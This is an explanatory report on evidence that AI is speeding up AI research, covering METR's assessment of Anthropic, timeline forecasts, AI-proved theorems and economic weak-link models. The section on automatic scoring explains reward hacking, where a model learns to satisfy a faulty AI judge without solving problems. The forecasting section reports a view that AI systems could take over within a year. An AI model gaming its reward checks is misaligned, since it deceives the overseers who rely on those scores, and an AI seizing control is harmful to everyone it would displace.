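The estimates of research returns and compute bottlenecks come from years when people did nearly all AI research. In the second half of 2026, outsiders got their first detailed look inside a company where AI does a good part of it. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The estimate applies to well-specified tasks, which have a clear goal and a gradable result. METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

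### What METR measured at Anthropic

Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that, from 12 August to 29 October, the equivalent of two and a half full-time METR staff interviewed about fifteen Anthropic employees and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. They did not try the unreleased models themselves. Chan and Huamani's Associated Press article, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026), reports that METR is funded by donations and takes no payment from AI companies, though they give it access and free use of their models.

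The main public evidence of acceleration is Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since October 2025, scores on it have risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8), so the last year's progress would have taken about two years at the old rate. But Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, points out that the interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. When METR tried other assumptions about how difficulty is spread across the tasks, its estimates ranged from 1.1, which would be hardly any acceleration, to 2.9. Most of these alternatives fitted the data about equally well.

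When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. METR said the difference might be because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies'.

Including unreleased models changes the result substantially. METR could date each one by when most Anthropic employees got access to it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that the public models alone can be read as showing a single jump at the Mythos model, with progress at the old rate before and after it. The internal models make that reading much harder to defend. However, Anthropic improved relatively slowly for a while before late 2025, which could make the later increase look larger than it is.

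METR guessed that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. It was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, but thought factors other than AI had probably played a large part in late 2025. Anthropic's staff disagreed about AI's share. One researcher said that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that they now try far more. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training without human help, although researchers described "signs of life".

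METR also looked for anything that might stop the acceleration and found no obvious bottleneck for the next year, according to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026). This finding would be the best direct evidence yet on whether scarce compute holds back AI research, but Anthropic redacted the analysis behind it.

Anthropic also redacted most of the other evidence that METR found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress and forecasts for future models, to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own and acknowledged that the redactions made them harder to check. METR also disclosed that Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divides compute between capabilities and safety, and that one member of METR's team had received a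 job offer from the company and declined it. METR added that it could lose access in future if it criticised redactions.

The published data support some acceleration at Anthropic, probably from slight to threefold. A more precise estimate requires trusting METR's judgement about evidence that only METR and Anthropic have seen.

### Anthropic's threshold for "dramatic" acceleration

Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for AI's acceleration of AI research. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains that the company meets it if it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research. The doubling must also be plausibly due to AI rather than to more compute or other inputs.

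In its public risk report of August 2026, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, but less than twofold. METR also read a private version, which was less definite. It gave a central estimate just below two, which Anthropic thought was more likely too high than too low, though the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated that one of the report's indicators implied a factor of 1.97 and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its mid-July models was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold.

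Anthropic changed its position in November. In *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, Zinner (2026) traces the wording through the documents for the company's stock market listing. In an amended prospectus, Anthropic said it "may imminently meet" the threshold. In a second amendment, on 10 November, it said it had met the threshold, because of what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress. The day before, in the document accompanying its new model Mythos 5.2, it had said that this model did not meet the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". Zinner thinks both statements can be true, since one is about a single model and the other is about where the research is going. Anthropic's declaration is therefore partly a forecast and should not be counted as a second measurement that confirms METR's.

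### Why eight times as much code isn't eight times as much progress

AI companies often publish figures much larger than two. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that its engineers ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did from 2021 to 2025. *即将IPO的大模型巨头，劝你暂停AI研究* (2026), from the Chinese technology site 智东西, reports that by May 2026 Claude was writing more than 80% of the code that Anthropic added to its codebase, up from single digits before February 2025. OpenAI's 100-fold rise in the share of research compute that goes to AI coding is larger still, but it measures how much AI the company uses rather than the benefit it gets.

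In July, METR (2026) published a calculation of how much research output rises when AI increases code output. If researchers used to spend half their time coding and AI helps only with that, the simplest economic model puts a researcher's output at the square root of code output times the square root of everything else. Eight times as much code then gives √8, or about 2.8, times as much research. This assumes that a line of code is worth as much as it used to be. If half the new lines are padding, or do things nobody would have bothered with before, research output rises by a factor of only √4, or 2.

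When researchers work faster, AI progress speeds up by a smaller factor. Cotra starts from effective compute, which grows through more training compute and better software. If each normally supplies half the growth, software has to improve three times as fast to double the overall growth rate while training compute grows as before. Software progress depends on experiments as well as labour. If the two matter equally and compute for experiments doesn't change, software progress rises with the square root of labour, so tripling its pace takes nine times the labour.

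| Speed-up of researchers' labour | Speed-up of software progress | Speed-up of overall progress |
|---|---|---|
| 2.8 times | 1.7 times | 1.3 times |
| 4 times | 2 times | 1.5 times |
| 9 times | 3 times | 2 times |
| 12 times | 3.5 times | 2.2 times |

Cotra's own estimate of the labour speed-up behind a doubling ranges from four to nine times, because the size of the doubling and AI's share in it are both uncertain. She raises it to about ten because faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner. A tenfold speed-up is like giving everyone at Anthropic ten days for every day that passes outside, which is worth more than a staff ten times as large.

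In informal emoji polls on Slack, Anthropic's staff said on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster. The table shows that this is compatible with progress at roughly twice the old rate. The polls are still poor evidence, as METR itself said. People are bad at judging how much AI helps them. In METR's first controlled experiment, in early 2025, experienced programmers thought AI had made them about 20% faster when it had made them about 20% slower.

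Better experiments have become difficult to run. METR (2026) reported in February that its newer trial gave an unreliable signal, mainly because many developers refused to take part if they had to do some of the work without AI. The developers who benefit most from AI are probably the most likely to refuse, so the trial would understate the speed-up. In May, a METR (2026) survey found that technical workers typically thought AI made them three times as fast but raised the value of their work only 1.4 to 2 times.

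Outside estimates for the leading companies were also modest until recently. *My picture of the present in AI* put the speed-up of research engineering at OpenAI and Anthropic at 1.4 times at the start of 2026 and about 1.6 times some months later. When Anthropic reported a fourfold gain in productivity, Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* said it was very unlikely that all their work had truly sped up fourfold, and that believing this would "radically shorten" the author's timelines. If METR is right about both the doubling and AI's share of it, Cotra's arithmetic implies a speed-up that is at least fourfold.

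More code could also leave the hardest part of research unchanged. According to 智东西, Anthropic's models now choose a better next step than the human researcher did in 64% of cases from real research records. Agents running on Claude also designed and ran all the experiments in one AI safety project and closed 97% of a performance gap, after two researchers had closed 23% of it in a week. But that project had a score to improve. METR tested less well-defined work in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). One task was to design new evaluations of AI, and METR's staff considered none of the models' designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

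### Telling a one-off speed-up from one that sustains itself

A doubled rate of progress doesn't show that the feedback loop can sustain itself. Suppose research returns are 1, no research is duplicated, and people and compute together double research effort every year, so that software efficiency also doubles every year. AI then triples research productivity, but only once. Software progress triples at first, but the easy ideas then run out faster, so progress slows to 1.5 times its rate without AI after one year, 1.2 times after two and 1.1 times after three. In the long run, software improves at the old rate but stays three times as efficient as it would have been without AI, a lead of about 19 months.

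Progress can stay at twice the old rate only if AI's contribution keeps growing. For progress to keep accelerating, that contribution must grow faster still, and enough of the growth must come from improvements that AI itself made. Twelve months of benchmark scores are consistent with either pattern. METR thinks the newest internal models make a lasting change more plausible than a single jump, but a year of faster progress might just be a one-off gain that is fading slowly.

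Much of an earlier acceleration in AI progress seems to have come from a single innovation. Epoch AI fitted several trend lines, some straight and some bending upwards, to four measures of AI ability and checked how well each line predicted later data. Three of the measures showed strong evidence of acceleration, apparently because developers had learned to train models that reason at length before answering. A new method like that can steepen a trend for a while even if AI played no part in discovering it.

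The most useful evidence would be AI's effect on research, measured the same way every few months, along with the growth of software efficiency, people and compute. If the effect keeps rising while software progress slows, ideas are getting harder to find faster than AI can compensate. If both keep rising without faster growth in people or compute, the loop is probably getting stronger. The time between successive internal models would also be useful, because it is so important in Ord's theorem. Anthropic already has much of this information. It let METR see estimates of algorithmic progress but not publish them.

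### What forecasters concluded from the METR report

The AI Futures Project, whose director Daniel Kokotajlo used to work at OpenAI, reacted within days. It forecasts two milestones. A *superhuman AI researcher* is AI so capable that a company would rather rely on it and dismiss all its human researchers than have the world's best human researchers with no AI. A *top-expert-dominating AI* is better than top human experts at virtually all tasks. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all expect the first in 2027 and give a 35% to 65% chance of the second arriving before 2028. Both forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows development by much.

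They took METR's report to mean that AI alone makes progress 1.7 times as fast. (If 80% of a doubling is due to AI, measured in logarithms, the factor is 2^0.8, or about 1.74.) In August even the most aggressive version of their model, Kokotajlo's, had put the chance of at least 1.7 by November below 4%. They then estimated the arrival of the superhuman AI researcher in several ways:

- If research judgement keeps improving at the recent rate, with no further speed-up, it arrives in July or September 2027.
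- If the share of research tasks that Anthropic has automated keeps rising as it has, it arrives in late 2027.
- If employees' own estimates of AI's help keep growing exponentially, it arrives in mid-2028.
- If the model keeps only those simulated futures in which AI speeds up progress 1.7-fold in November 2026, the median arrival is February 2027.

The agreement among these results is weaker evidence than it seems, because nearly all of them start from data about one company. The February date is the weakest result. When something happens that a model gave a very low probability, the model may be wrong, and keeping only the few simulated futures that match what happened doesn't fix it. Lifland and colleagues looked for the mistake but reached no firm conclusion.

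Other forecasters have also changed their forecasts. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 not far below 50%. He reports that Dwarkesh Patel now expects superintelligence by 2030. He also reports that the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano thinks AI progress is about to become very fast, and that AI systems could take over within 6 to 12 months.

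| Source | Event | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues | Superhuman AI researcher | Likely during 2027 |
| Lifland and colleagues | AI better than top experts at virtually all tasks | 35% to 65% before 2028 |
| Mowshowitz | Superhuman AI researcher | Somewhat below 50% during 2027 |
| Patel, as reported by Mowshowitz | Superintelligence | Expected by 2030 |
| Christiano, as reported by Mowshowitz | AI takeover | Possible within 6 to 12 months of November 2026 |
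| Cotra | Superintelligence | Within a year, if the acceleration compounds |

Cotra calls her entry a naive extrapolation, and it depends entirely on the "if". Naam would reject that condition because he estimates that the loop is five to ten times too weak to sustain itself.

### How earlier forecasts have done

The AI Futures Project has made enough specific predictions to have a track record. In April 2025 it published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI goes from fully automated coding to superintelligence during 2027. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, checked the scenario's predictions the following February and found that the quantities were changing at about 65% of the predicted pace. In July they revised the figure to about 75%. At 65%, the rise from automated coding to superintelligence would run from late 2027 to mid-2029.

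Yet by their reading of METR's report, the speed-up that AI brings to research is now five months ahead of the scenario. Forecasters can overestimate how fast AI scores rise while underestimating how much a given score will help researchers, and the second error matters more for an intelligence explosion. Because the first error makes forecasts too bold and the second makes them too cautious, the overall record is hard to sum up as either.

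The project's dates have moved a lot within a single year. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026), Kokotajlo moved his median date for an *automated coder* from late 2029 to mid-2028. This is an earlier milestone, the point at which a leading company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for their work. He moved the date partly because new data led him to think that METR's time horizon doubles every 4 months instead of every 5.5. He was also impressed by Claude Opus 4.6, and lowered the length of the tasks he thought an automated coder would need to complete 80% of the time from three years to one. At one doubling every four months, this change alone brings the date forward by about six months.

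By August the forecasters had become dissatisfied with this method. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) admitted that nobody knew which time horizon an automated coder would need, or whether any finite one would be enough. They preferred to take the speed-up AI gives programmers, subtract 1, and project how often the remainder doubles, so a rise from 1.5 to 2 counts as one doubling. The new method shortened their forecasts only slightly, but METR's report three months later moved them much further.

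Others were surprised too, including Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher at Redwood Research, who had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026. Mowshowitz thinks they should have listened to the companies, since six weeks before METR's assessment Anthropic had reported a speed-up of at least 1.5 times. The criticism is fair, but Anthropic was preparing to sell shares, which gave it a reason to make its technology sound powerful, and its own staff disagreed about AI's role.

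Not long before, METR had treated large accelerations as a future possibility. Its *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025) said that, if recent trends continued, AI might match human researchers on difficult months-long projects in "under a decade".

### Why the probabilities are hard to compare

Mowshowitz points out that people use the word "timelines" for the arrival of a particular capability, for its effects on the physical world, for the point after which human decisions no longer matter, and even for human extinction. Patel's forecast of 2030 and the AI Futures Project's forecast of 2027 refer to different events, so both could be right. Christiano's forecast of 6 to 12 months is for when a takeover becomes possible, so someone could accept it and still think a takeover probably won't happen then.

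The forecasts' conditions differ as well. A forecast that assumes no deliberate slowdown isn't directly comparable with one that includes the chance of a slowdown, which has risen now that leading companies are calling for one. The forecasters also aren't independent of each other. Greenblatt, Kokotajlo and Lifland commented on Cotra's post before she published it, and the AI Futures Project used one of Tom Davidson's models. If one of them has drawn the wrong conclusion from Anthropic's benchmark scores, the others have probably erred in the same direction.

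Forecasts of a superhuman AI researcher are not forecasts of a singularity, either. Such an AI would complete the loop, but whether progress then accelerated would still depend on research returns, compute and training time. Davidson and Houlden estimate about a 60% chance that, once AI has taken over the research, software gains would compress more than three years of progress into one. If a superhuman AI researcher has an even chance of arriving in 2027, their estimate implies about a 30% chance that it arrives then and leads to such an acceleration, before allowing for a deliberate slowdown.

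## A singularity confined to tasks with checkable answers

METR estimates that Anthropic now improves its models about twice as fast, but the estimate covers only tasks with a clear goal and a gradable result. Developers make their fastest progress on such tasks because a program can grade a model's attempts and the model can learn from the grades. An intelligence explosion might therefore transform mathematics and programming while AI's other abilities improved at an ordinary pace.

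### Training with an automatic score

Developers use the marks in reinforcement learning, the stage of training that reinforces whatever led to success. A common version scores a group of attempts at the same problem and compares each score with the group's average. Suppose a model gets one point for each success and succeeds in two of eight attempts. The average is 0.25, so each success is 0.75 above it and each failure is 0.25 below. The algorithm strengthens whatever produced the successes and weakens whatever produced the failures. If all eight attempts fail, none differs from the average and the model learns nothing, so training needs a steady supply of problems that the model can solve some of the time.

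AI can provide some of that supply. Liu, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *What Improves, Who Drives It*, a survey of self-improving AI, describe a system called R-Zero that alternately trains a challenger to set problems and a solver to answer them. Another system, Absolute Zero, invents reasoning tasks and runs code to check the answers. If a program can check everything, such a loop can run without people, as fast as the chips allow.

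Most work has no such program, so companies pay experts to create a substitute. The blog post *Making sense of Recursive Self Improvement* (invertedpassion, 2026) puts the industry that sells training data and environments to AI companies at $10 billion. To teach a model about cross-border leveraged buyouts (purchases of foreign companies with mostly borrowed money), an expert builds a simulated office with documents and spreadsheets and writes down what counts as success. AI companies buy thousands of these environments.

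Having another AI judge the answers is cheaper, but the judge makes mistakes, and these matter more as the problems get harder. Suppose a model solves a problem in 1% of its attempts and the judge wrongly accepts 2% of the failures. In 10,000 attempts, 100 right answers and 198 wrong ones earn a reward, so about two thirds of the rewards go to wrong answers. If the model succeeds only once in 10,000 attempts, about 200 wrong answers earn a reward for every right one. The model then learns to produce answers the judge accepts instead of solving the problem, which researchers call reward hacking. A proof checker almost never accepts a wrong proof, so it remains useful even when right answers are very rare.

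### Mathematics in 2026

In January, Jeremy Avigad of Carnegie Mellon University was still telling audiences that AI had not had a substantial impact on mathematics. By November, AI had "suddenly" become very good at proving theorems, he writes in *The Future of Mathematics* (Avigad, 2026).

After a run of minor results early in the year, AI disproved the unit distance conjecture in May, which concerns how many pairs among n dots can be exactly one unit apart. Patel notes in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026) that an OpenAI model later solved the Millennium Prize problem on the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow in 88 hours. On 6 October OpenAI posted 722 papers on 372 problems. They included a proof of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, a step towards the Riemann hypothesis, and several results on percolation, the study of how things spread through random networks.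 Häggström recalls in *What I write about the day after the most earth-shattering event* (2026) that he failed to solve those percolation problems in the 1990s and early 2000s.

OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026). The 372 problems it made progress on are about 9% of that total. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI counted 63% of the 372 as fully solved, or about 6% of all the problems the model tried, and another 27% as solved in special cases.

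A 6% success rate is impressive on problems that mathematicians had left open, and the attempts were cheap. Most of the results came from a single prompt to a single agent, as Dent (2026) reports in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*. According to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, the average result took the equivalent of about three hours of ChatGPT Pro. Leech and colleagues very roughly estimate the cost of that at $100 to $1,000. If each failure cost as much as each success, the total cost per result would be about eleven times higher, still far less than a mathematician's annual salary.

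About 45% of the papers came with code in Lean, a programming language in which a computer checks every step of a proof. OpenAI soon withdrew three papers, all without Lean code, because of a sign error. But Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians learning Lean, explains that someone still has to check what the code proves. One natural way to state Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean is that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ when a, b, c and n are natural numbers and n is at least 3. Lean counts 0 as a natural number, so a = b = c = 0 makes this statement false. Lean will still accept the statement as well-formed, but it will reject any proof of it.

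Of the 290 OpenAI theorems with Lean code, about 38 have code that does not state the paper's main theorem. The code for a paper on Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, states only one of the paper's corollaries. The company Axiom has a Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups, but the theorem's statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions. The Xena post says the best evidence that those definitions are correct is that Axiom's system proved the theorem from them.

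In December OpenAI posted six papers that claim to disprove the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture. They describe a space that can be matched continuously, but not smoothly, to the four-dimensional sphere. According to GeekRadar's *OpenAI’s four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere* (2026), a public build report shows that the proof checker Lean accepted a proof of one such counterexample, which is enough to disprove the conjecture. The Lean proof does not cover the papers' further claim that there are infinitely many.

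### Why mathematics is more than proof

All of these results answer questions that people had already asked. In *Mathematics is Much More than Proof*, Ord argues that choosing the question is a separate skill and often most of the work. Mathematicians once spent about half their working time on numerical calculation, until machines took it over. Software later took over much of the manipulation of formulas. Ord thinks machines are now taking over proof too, leaving mathematicians to ask good questions and open new fields.

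A faster prover can't make up for a lack of good questions. There are more possible statements short enough to fit on one line of a journal page than there are particles in the observable universe. A machine that went through them in order, proving each true one in a microsecond, would not reach the unit distance problem before the stars burned out. Ord also measures a question's contribution in bits. A yes-or-no question and its answer together make a theorem, and the answer supplies only one bit, so the question contains the rest. This shows how much of a discovery can lie in the choice of problem, though it doesn't measure difficulty, since a one-bit answer can take centuries to find.

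Ord thinks that creating new fields matters even more. Nineteenth-century mathematicians extended geometry to higher dimensions, curved spaces and fractals. Someone could have explained their ideas to Euclid in an afternoon, but nobody thought of them for two thousand years. Ord sees very little evidence that AI can do such work, and he points out that developers have no reliable score to train it on. In an interview, Patel and Grant Sanderson, who runs the mathematics channel 3Blue1Brown, discussed how verifying a conceptual breakthrough can take a century, which is too long for the result to be useful in training a model.

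Ord wrote in August, before the largest batch of results, but those results do not refute his argument. Patel grants that progress has been greatest in areas such as finding counterexamples. This understates the progress, because only 78 of October's 372 results were counterexamples and most of the others were general proofs. AI has become good at nearly every kind of proof but has not yet shown that it can choose what to prove.

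Many new theorems may also benefit people less than their number suggests. In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) knew of no direct practical use for any of the October results, though he had no doubt that some would come once mathematicians understood the new ideas. According to *OpenAI maths release* (Constantin, 2026), the mathematicians advising OpenAI called the papers "the beginning, not the completion". If only people can do the work of understanding the ideas, it will proceed at human speed, but Aaronson allows that AI might do it too.

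### Uneven abilities outside mathematics

The same models still make mistakes that most people would not. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that people find easy, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in families of four close variants. The five best models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try, but on average they answered all four variants correctly four times each in only 86% of the families.

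The scores below are for that stricter test.

| Type of question | GPT-6.2 Astra | Gemini 4 Carbon | Claude Fable 5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics and algorithms | 98.3% | 97.5% | 83.3% |
| Reasoning and language | 88.9% | 83.7% | 83.3% |
| Space and position | 90.1% | 73.1% | 74.3% |
| Vision | 90.2% | 69.9% | 62.4% |

Errors of visual perception made up 73% of the wrong answers across all the models, and longer reasoning hardly helped. Switching Gemini 4 Carbon from low to high reasoning effort raised its score by 42 points in mathematics and algorithms but by only 3 in vision. Further reasoning can revise an argument, but it seems unable to recover details that the model missed in a picture. *HumanSightBench* (2026) also found consistent weaknesses, using a separate set of 2,876 visual questions that are easy for people.

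Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one of a small group of models got wrong, so the test exaggerates how often models fail in ordinary use. Individuals answered 91% of the original questions, one per family, correctly, which is fewer than the best models did. But in a larger set of candidate questions, people did worst on mathematics and algorithms and best on vision, and the models did the opposite.

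A lack of checkable answers can't explain this pattern, because a program can easily check a count of mugs. Checkable answers make fast progress possible, but developers still have to train the model on the task, and the model has to take in the relevant information. When both happen, a gap can close quickly. On the strict vision test, GPT-6 Astra scored 74% and its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, scored 90%.

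### Chaos and slow experiments

In some fields even a perfect scorer would leave a limit. The weather is chaotic, meaning that small errors in measuring its present state grow exponentially. If the error doubles every D days, a forecast remains useful for

D × log₂(largest tolerable error / initial error)

days. With D = 2 and an initial error 1/32 of the tolerable one, that is ten days. Measurements a thousand times more precise would add only 20 days, and a millionfold improvement only 40. Real weather is less forgiving, because errors in small features such as single clouds grow much faster and then spread to larger ones. Meteorologists generally put the limit for day-to-day forecasts at about two weeks. Anyone can score a forecast simply by waiting, so the obstacle isn't a missing score. Nor is it a shortage of computation, as in the complexity argument against an explosion, since no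 amount of thinking can supply the missing measurements.

Intelligence can also help by predicting averages, such as the typical temperature of a future decade, or by continually correcting a system instead of forecasting it, as a cyclist does to stay upright.

The slower the experiments, the more time an AI can save by having better ideas to test. Suppose researchers want a drug that prevents dementia, each idea takes one year to work out and five years to test, and one idea in ten succeeds. If they try one idea at a time, they need 60 years on average. An AI that thought instantly but had no better ideas would cut that to 50 years. If half its ideas worked, it would need only two trials on average, or ten years. Running trials side by side would save more time, but finding a drug that works would still take at least five years.

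Good judgement therefore matters much more than speed here, but it is hard to acquire when each result takes five years. Researchers can instead measure an early sign, such as a blood test result, but a drug may improve that sign without preventing the disease. This is the same problem as reward hacking.

### Whether AI research is itself checkable

If AI research has checkable answers, as mathematics does, fast progress in a few checkable fields might spread to other fields, because better AI research produces better AI for everything. Patel, who expects superintelligence by 2030, makes this case. He agrees with Ord that mathematicians want understanding, so inventing group theory matters more than settling any one conjecture. But he thinks the priorities are reversed in AI research, where a company wants a training method that works, whether or not anyone can explain it. Testing thousands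 of candidate methods would therefore be enormously valuable in AI, even though the same approach would have limited value in mathematics.

His example of an advance that came from connecting existing ideas is the Transformer. Before it appeared in 2017, several researchers had seen that attention, its central mechanism, could pass information across long texts and speed up training. Sholto Douglas, an AI researcher and a friend of Patel's, argues that people could have invented it two years earlier. If so, a persistent AI that knew all the literature might have invented it early too. But this judgement is made with hindsight, and it leaves out the many combinations of known ideas that produced nothing useful.

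Cindy Wu objected on X that "climbing a metric involves defining it". Wu thinks most of the work of building general AI is turning vague goals into measures that a model can improve on without gaming them, and that Patel skips this work when he says AI will automate the data.

Patel replies that good measures already exist. One is held-out loss, a model's error in predicting text it has not seen. Others are how quickly a model masters an unfamiliar video game, how many open mathematical problems it solves, and whether a model trained only on writing from before 1700 could work out general relativity. He adds that improvements found on one measure tend to carry over to others. Researchers designed the Transformer for translation, but it also proved good at generating images. They developed reasoning models on school mathematics and simple programs, and those models became useful in many other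 fields.

Patel has the stronger argument about pretraining. Held-out loss takes little compute to measure and is hard to game as long as the test text stays out of the training data, and for years models with lower loss have also had broader abilities. But because the loss is averaged over a lot of text, it gives little indication of which abilities have improved. The test with writing from before 1700 would be more informative, but each attempt would require training a whole model.

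Cindy Wu's objection is stronger for the later stages of training, where companies still buy thousands of environments with success criteria written by experts. Patel's evidence that machine-learning researchers can improve data without other expertise comes from pretraining and doesn't cover this work. METR's tests also support the objection, since its staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful. Liu and colleagues add that a system that gets better at its tasks doesn't necessarily get better at producing further improvements. The ability to produce improvements is the most important one to measure in the loop, but also one of the slowest, because researchers have to wait and see how good the system's successors are.

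Even so, AI research could extend progress beyond checkable fields without a good measure for every job. Suppose a profession can provide 100 reliable judgements a year, and today's methods need 10,000 to train a model for it, which would take a century to collect. A method that needed a hundredth as many could train the model on one year's judgements, and AI could develop that method entirely on checkable tasks, such as unfamiliar video games. This is the most plausible route from a narrow explosion to a general one, though it would not help with work that nobody can judge reliably.

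### How to tell whether the gains spread

After the October results, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus wrote in *Brief remark on OpenAI’s giant math drop* (Marcus, 2026) that the new system could be a real step towards general AI, or a clever use of Lean and synthetic data that would not work outside fields with checkable answers. More mathematical results can't settle which is right, however famous the problems, but other observations could.

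| What to watch | If gains spread | If they stay confined |
|---|---|---|
| Skills that developers did not train for | Rise soon after mathematics and programming | Stay nearly flat |
| Expert judgements needed for each new skill | Fall with every generation of models | Stay about the same |
| AI-designed tests of AI | Predict how well models do in real use | Give high scores to models that disappoint |
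| AI's role in mathematics | Mathematicians adopt its questions and concepts | It mostly answers questions that people ask |

The second row may be the most informative. A company that buys environments for a hundred professions will produce a model that is good at those professions, and from outside this will look like general intelligence. If the hundred-and-first profession costs as much to add as the first, the company has paid to extend the range of checkable tasks. Progress would then depend on expert time rather than the speed of AI. Invertedpassion expects AI to reduce the cost of adding professions, partly by interviewing the experts itself, but still predicts that superintelligence will be uneven.

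## A singularity in software with little effect on the economy

AI that outperformed people at every task with a checkable answer could still leave most of the economy much as it is. A phone company has to design, make and ship its phones and persuade people to buy them, and better software design speeds up only part of the first step. Tasks that are still slow or scarce limit total output however well the other tasks go, and economists call them weak links.

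### What infinite software would be worth

The most detailed attempt to measure the effect of weak links comes from two economists at Stanford. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, model the economy as a fixed list of tasks, each of which either people or machines can do. The elasticity of substitution σ between tasks is below 1, so a shortage of one task caps total output. Suppose that tasks accounting for a share s of all spending become infinitely productive, and that people produce as much of everything else as before. Total output is then multiplied by

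(1/(1 − s))^(σ/(1 − σ))

Software is about 2% of US GDP. If σ is 0.5, the formula implies that infinite software would multiply output by 1/0.98, or about 1.02. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, concludes that it would make the country "just 2% richer". The gain is small because the other 98% of the economy would be as limited as before, even though software would no longer hold it back.

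| Tasks that become infinitely productive | Output, σ = 0.3 | Output, σ = 0.5 | Output, σ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software (2% of spending) | × 1.01 | × 1.02 | × 1.06 |
| All cognitive work (a third) | × 1.19 | × 1.5 | × 3.4 |
| Everything except 5% | × 3.6 | × 20 | × 8,000 |

The value of σ has little effect on the results for software but a very large one when AI can do most things. Jones and Tonetti use 0.3, mainly because studies of how businesses substitute machines for workers find values near that. Such studies cover small changes, as Davidson objected in the case of AI research. Jones and Tonetti have better evidence from computers. Computing power has grown many millions of times, yet the share of US business income that goes to computers fell from about 4.3% around 2000 to 3.0%. If computing could easily have replaced other inputs, its share should have risen.

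The figures in the middle row of the table are probably too low, because they leave out anything that the people who used to do cognitive work would produce afterwards. If those people all moved into the remaining human jobs and did them as well as the people already there, twice as many people would do that work. With σ at 0.3 and no extra machines, output would then rise by about 48% instead of 19%. For software, the same correction adds at most another 2%.

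Even a 50% gain happens only once. Spread over a decade, it would add about four percentage points a year to growth and then stop. For growth to stay higher, machines have to keep taking over new tasks, or AI has to speed up the research that makes everything else more productive, and the formula includes neither.

### What automation did for growth after 1950

Jones and Tonetti first estimated how much automation had contributed in the past. A firm replaces a worker with a machine when the machine becomes slightly cheaper, so the switch saves almost nothing at first. The gain comes later, because the machine keeps improving and the worker mostly doesn't. They estimate that in US private business, machines have improved at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people at the tasks each does. At that rate, the cost of using a machine for a task, relative to human work, falls by about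 half in the 20 years after the switch.

By one count, machines did a third of the tasks in US business in 1950 and 81% in 2023, taking over about 1.7% of the remaining human tasks each year. Total factor productivity, which is output per unit of labour and capital combined, grew by 1.2% a year over that period. If machines had kept improving but taken over no more tasks after 1950, at least 87% of that growth would have been lost, because the two thirds of tasks still done by people would have limited output.

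The weak point is the count of automated tasks, which Jones and Tonetti call a "heroic measurement". They asked ChatGPT to list each industry's essential tasks and judge how far firms had automated each one in each decade. If the true rate of automation was half ChatGPT's estimate, the estimated gap between machines and people falls from at least 3.6 points a year to at least 0.1.

### Two scenarios for the coming decades

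To look ahead, Jones and Tonetti add a feedback loop in which automation raises output, higher output pays for more research, and research improves machines, which then take over more tasks. In one scenario, machines keep improving at the rate they have across US business. In the other, which Jones calls "Moore's Law everywhere", all machines improve as fast as those in the computer industry, where the annual rate of improvement is 9.5 percentage points higher than for people. The figures below come from Jones's simulations of May 2026.

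| | The past continues | Moore's Law everywhere |
|---|---|---|
| Growth in income per person at the start, in 2020 | 2.0% | 4.7% |
| Growth in 2040 | 2.3% | 13% |
| Income in 2040, compared with steady 2% growth | 4% higher | 3.2 times as high |
| Income in 2060, compared with steady 2% growth | 15% higher | infinite, unless some tasks always need people |

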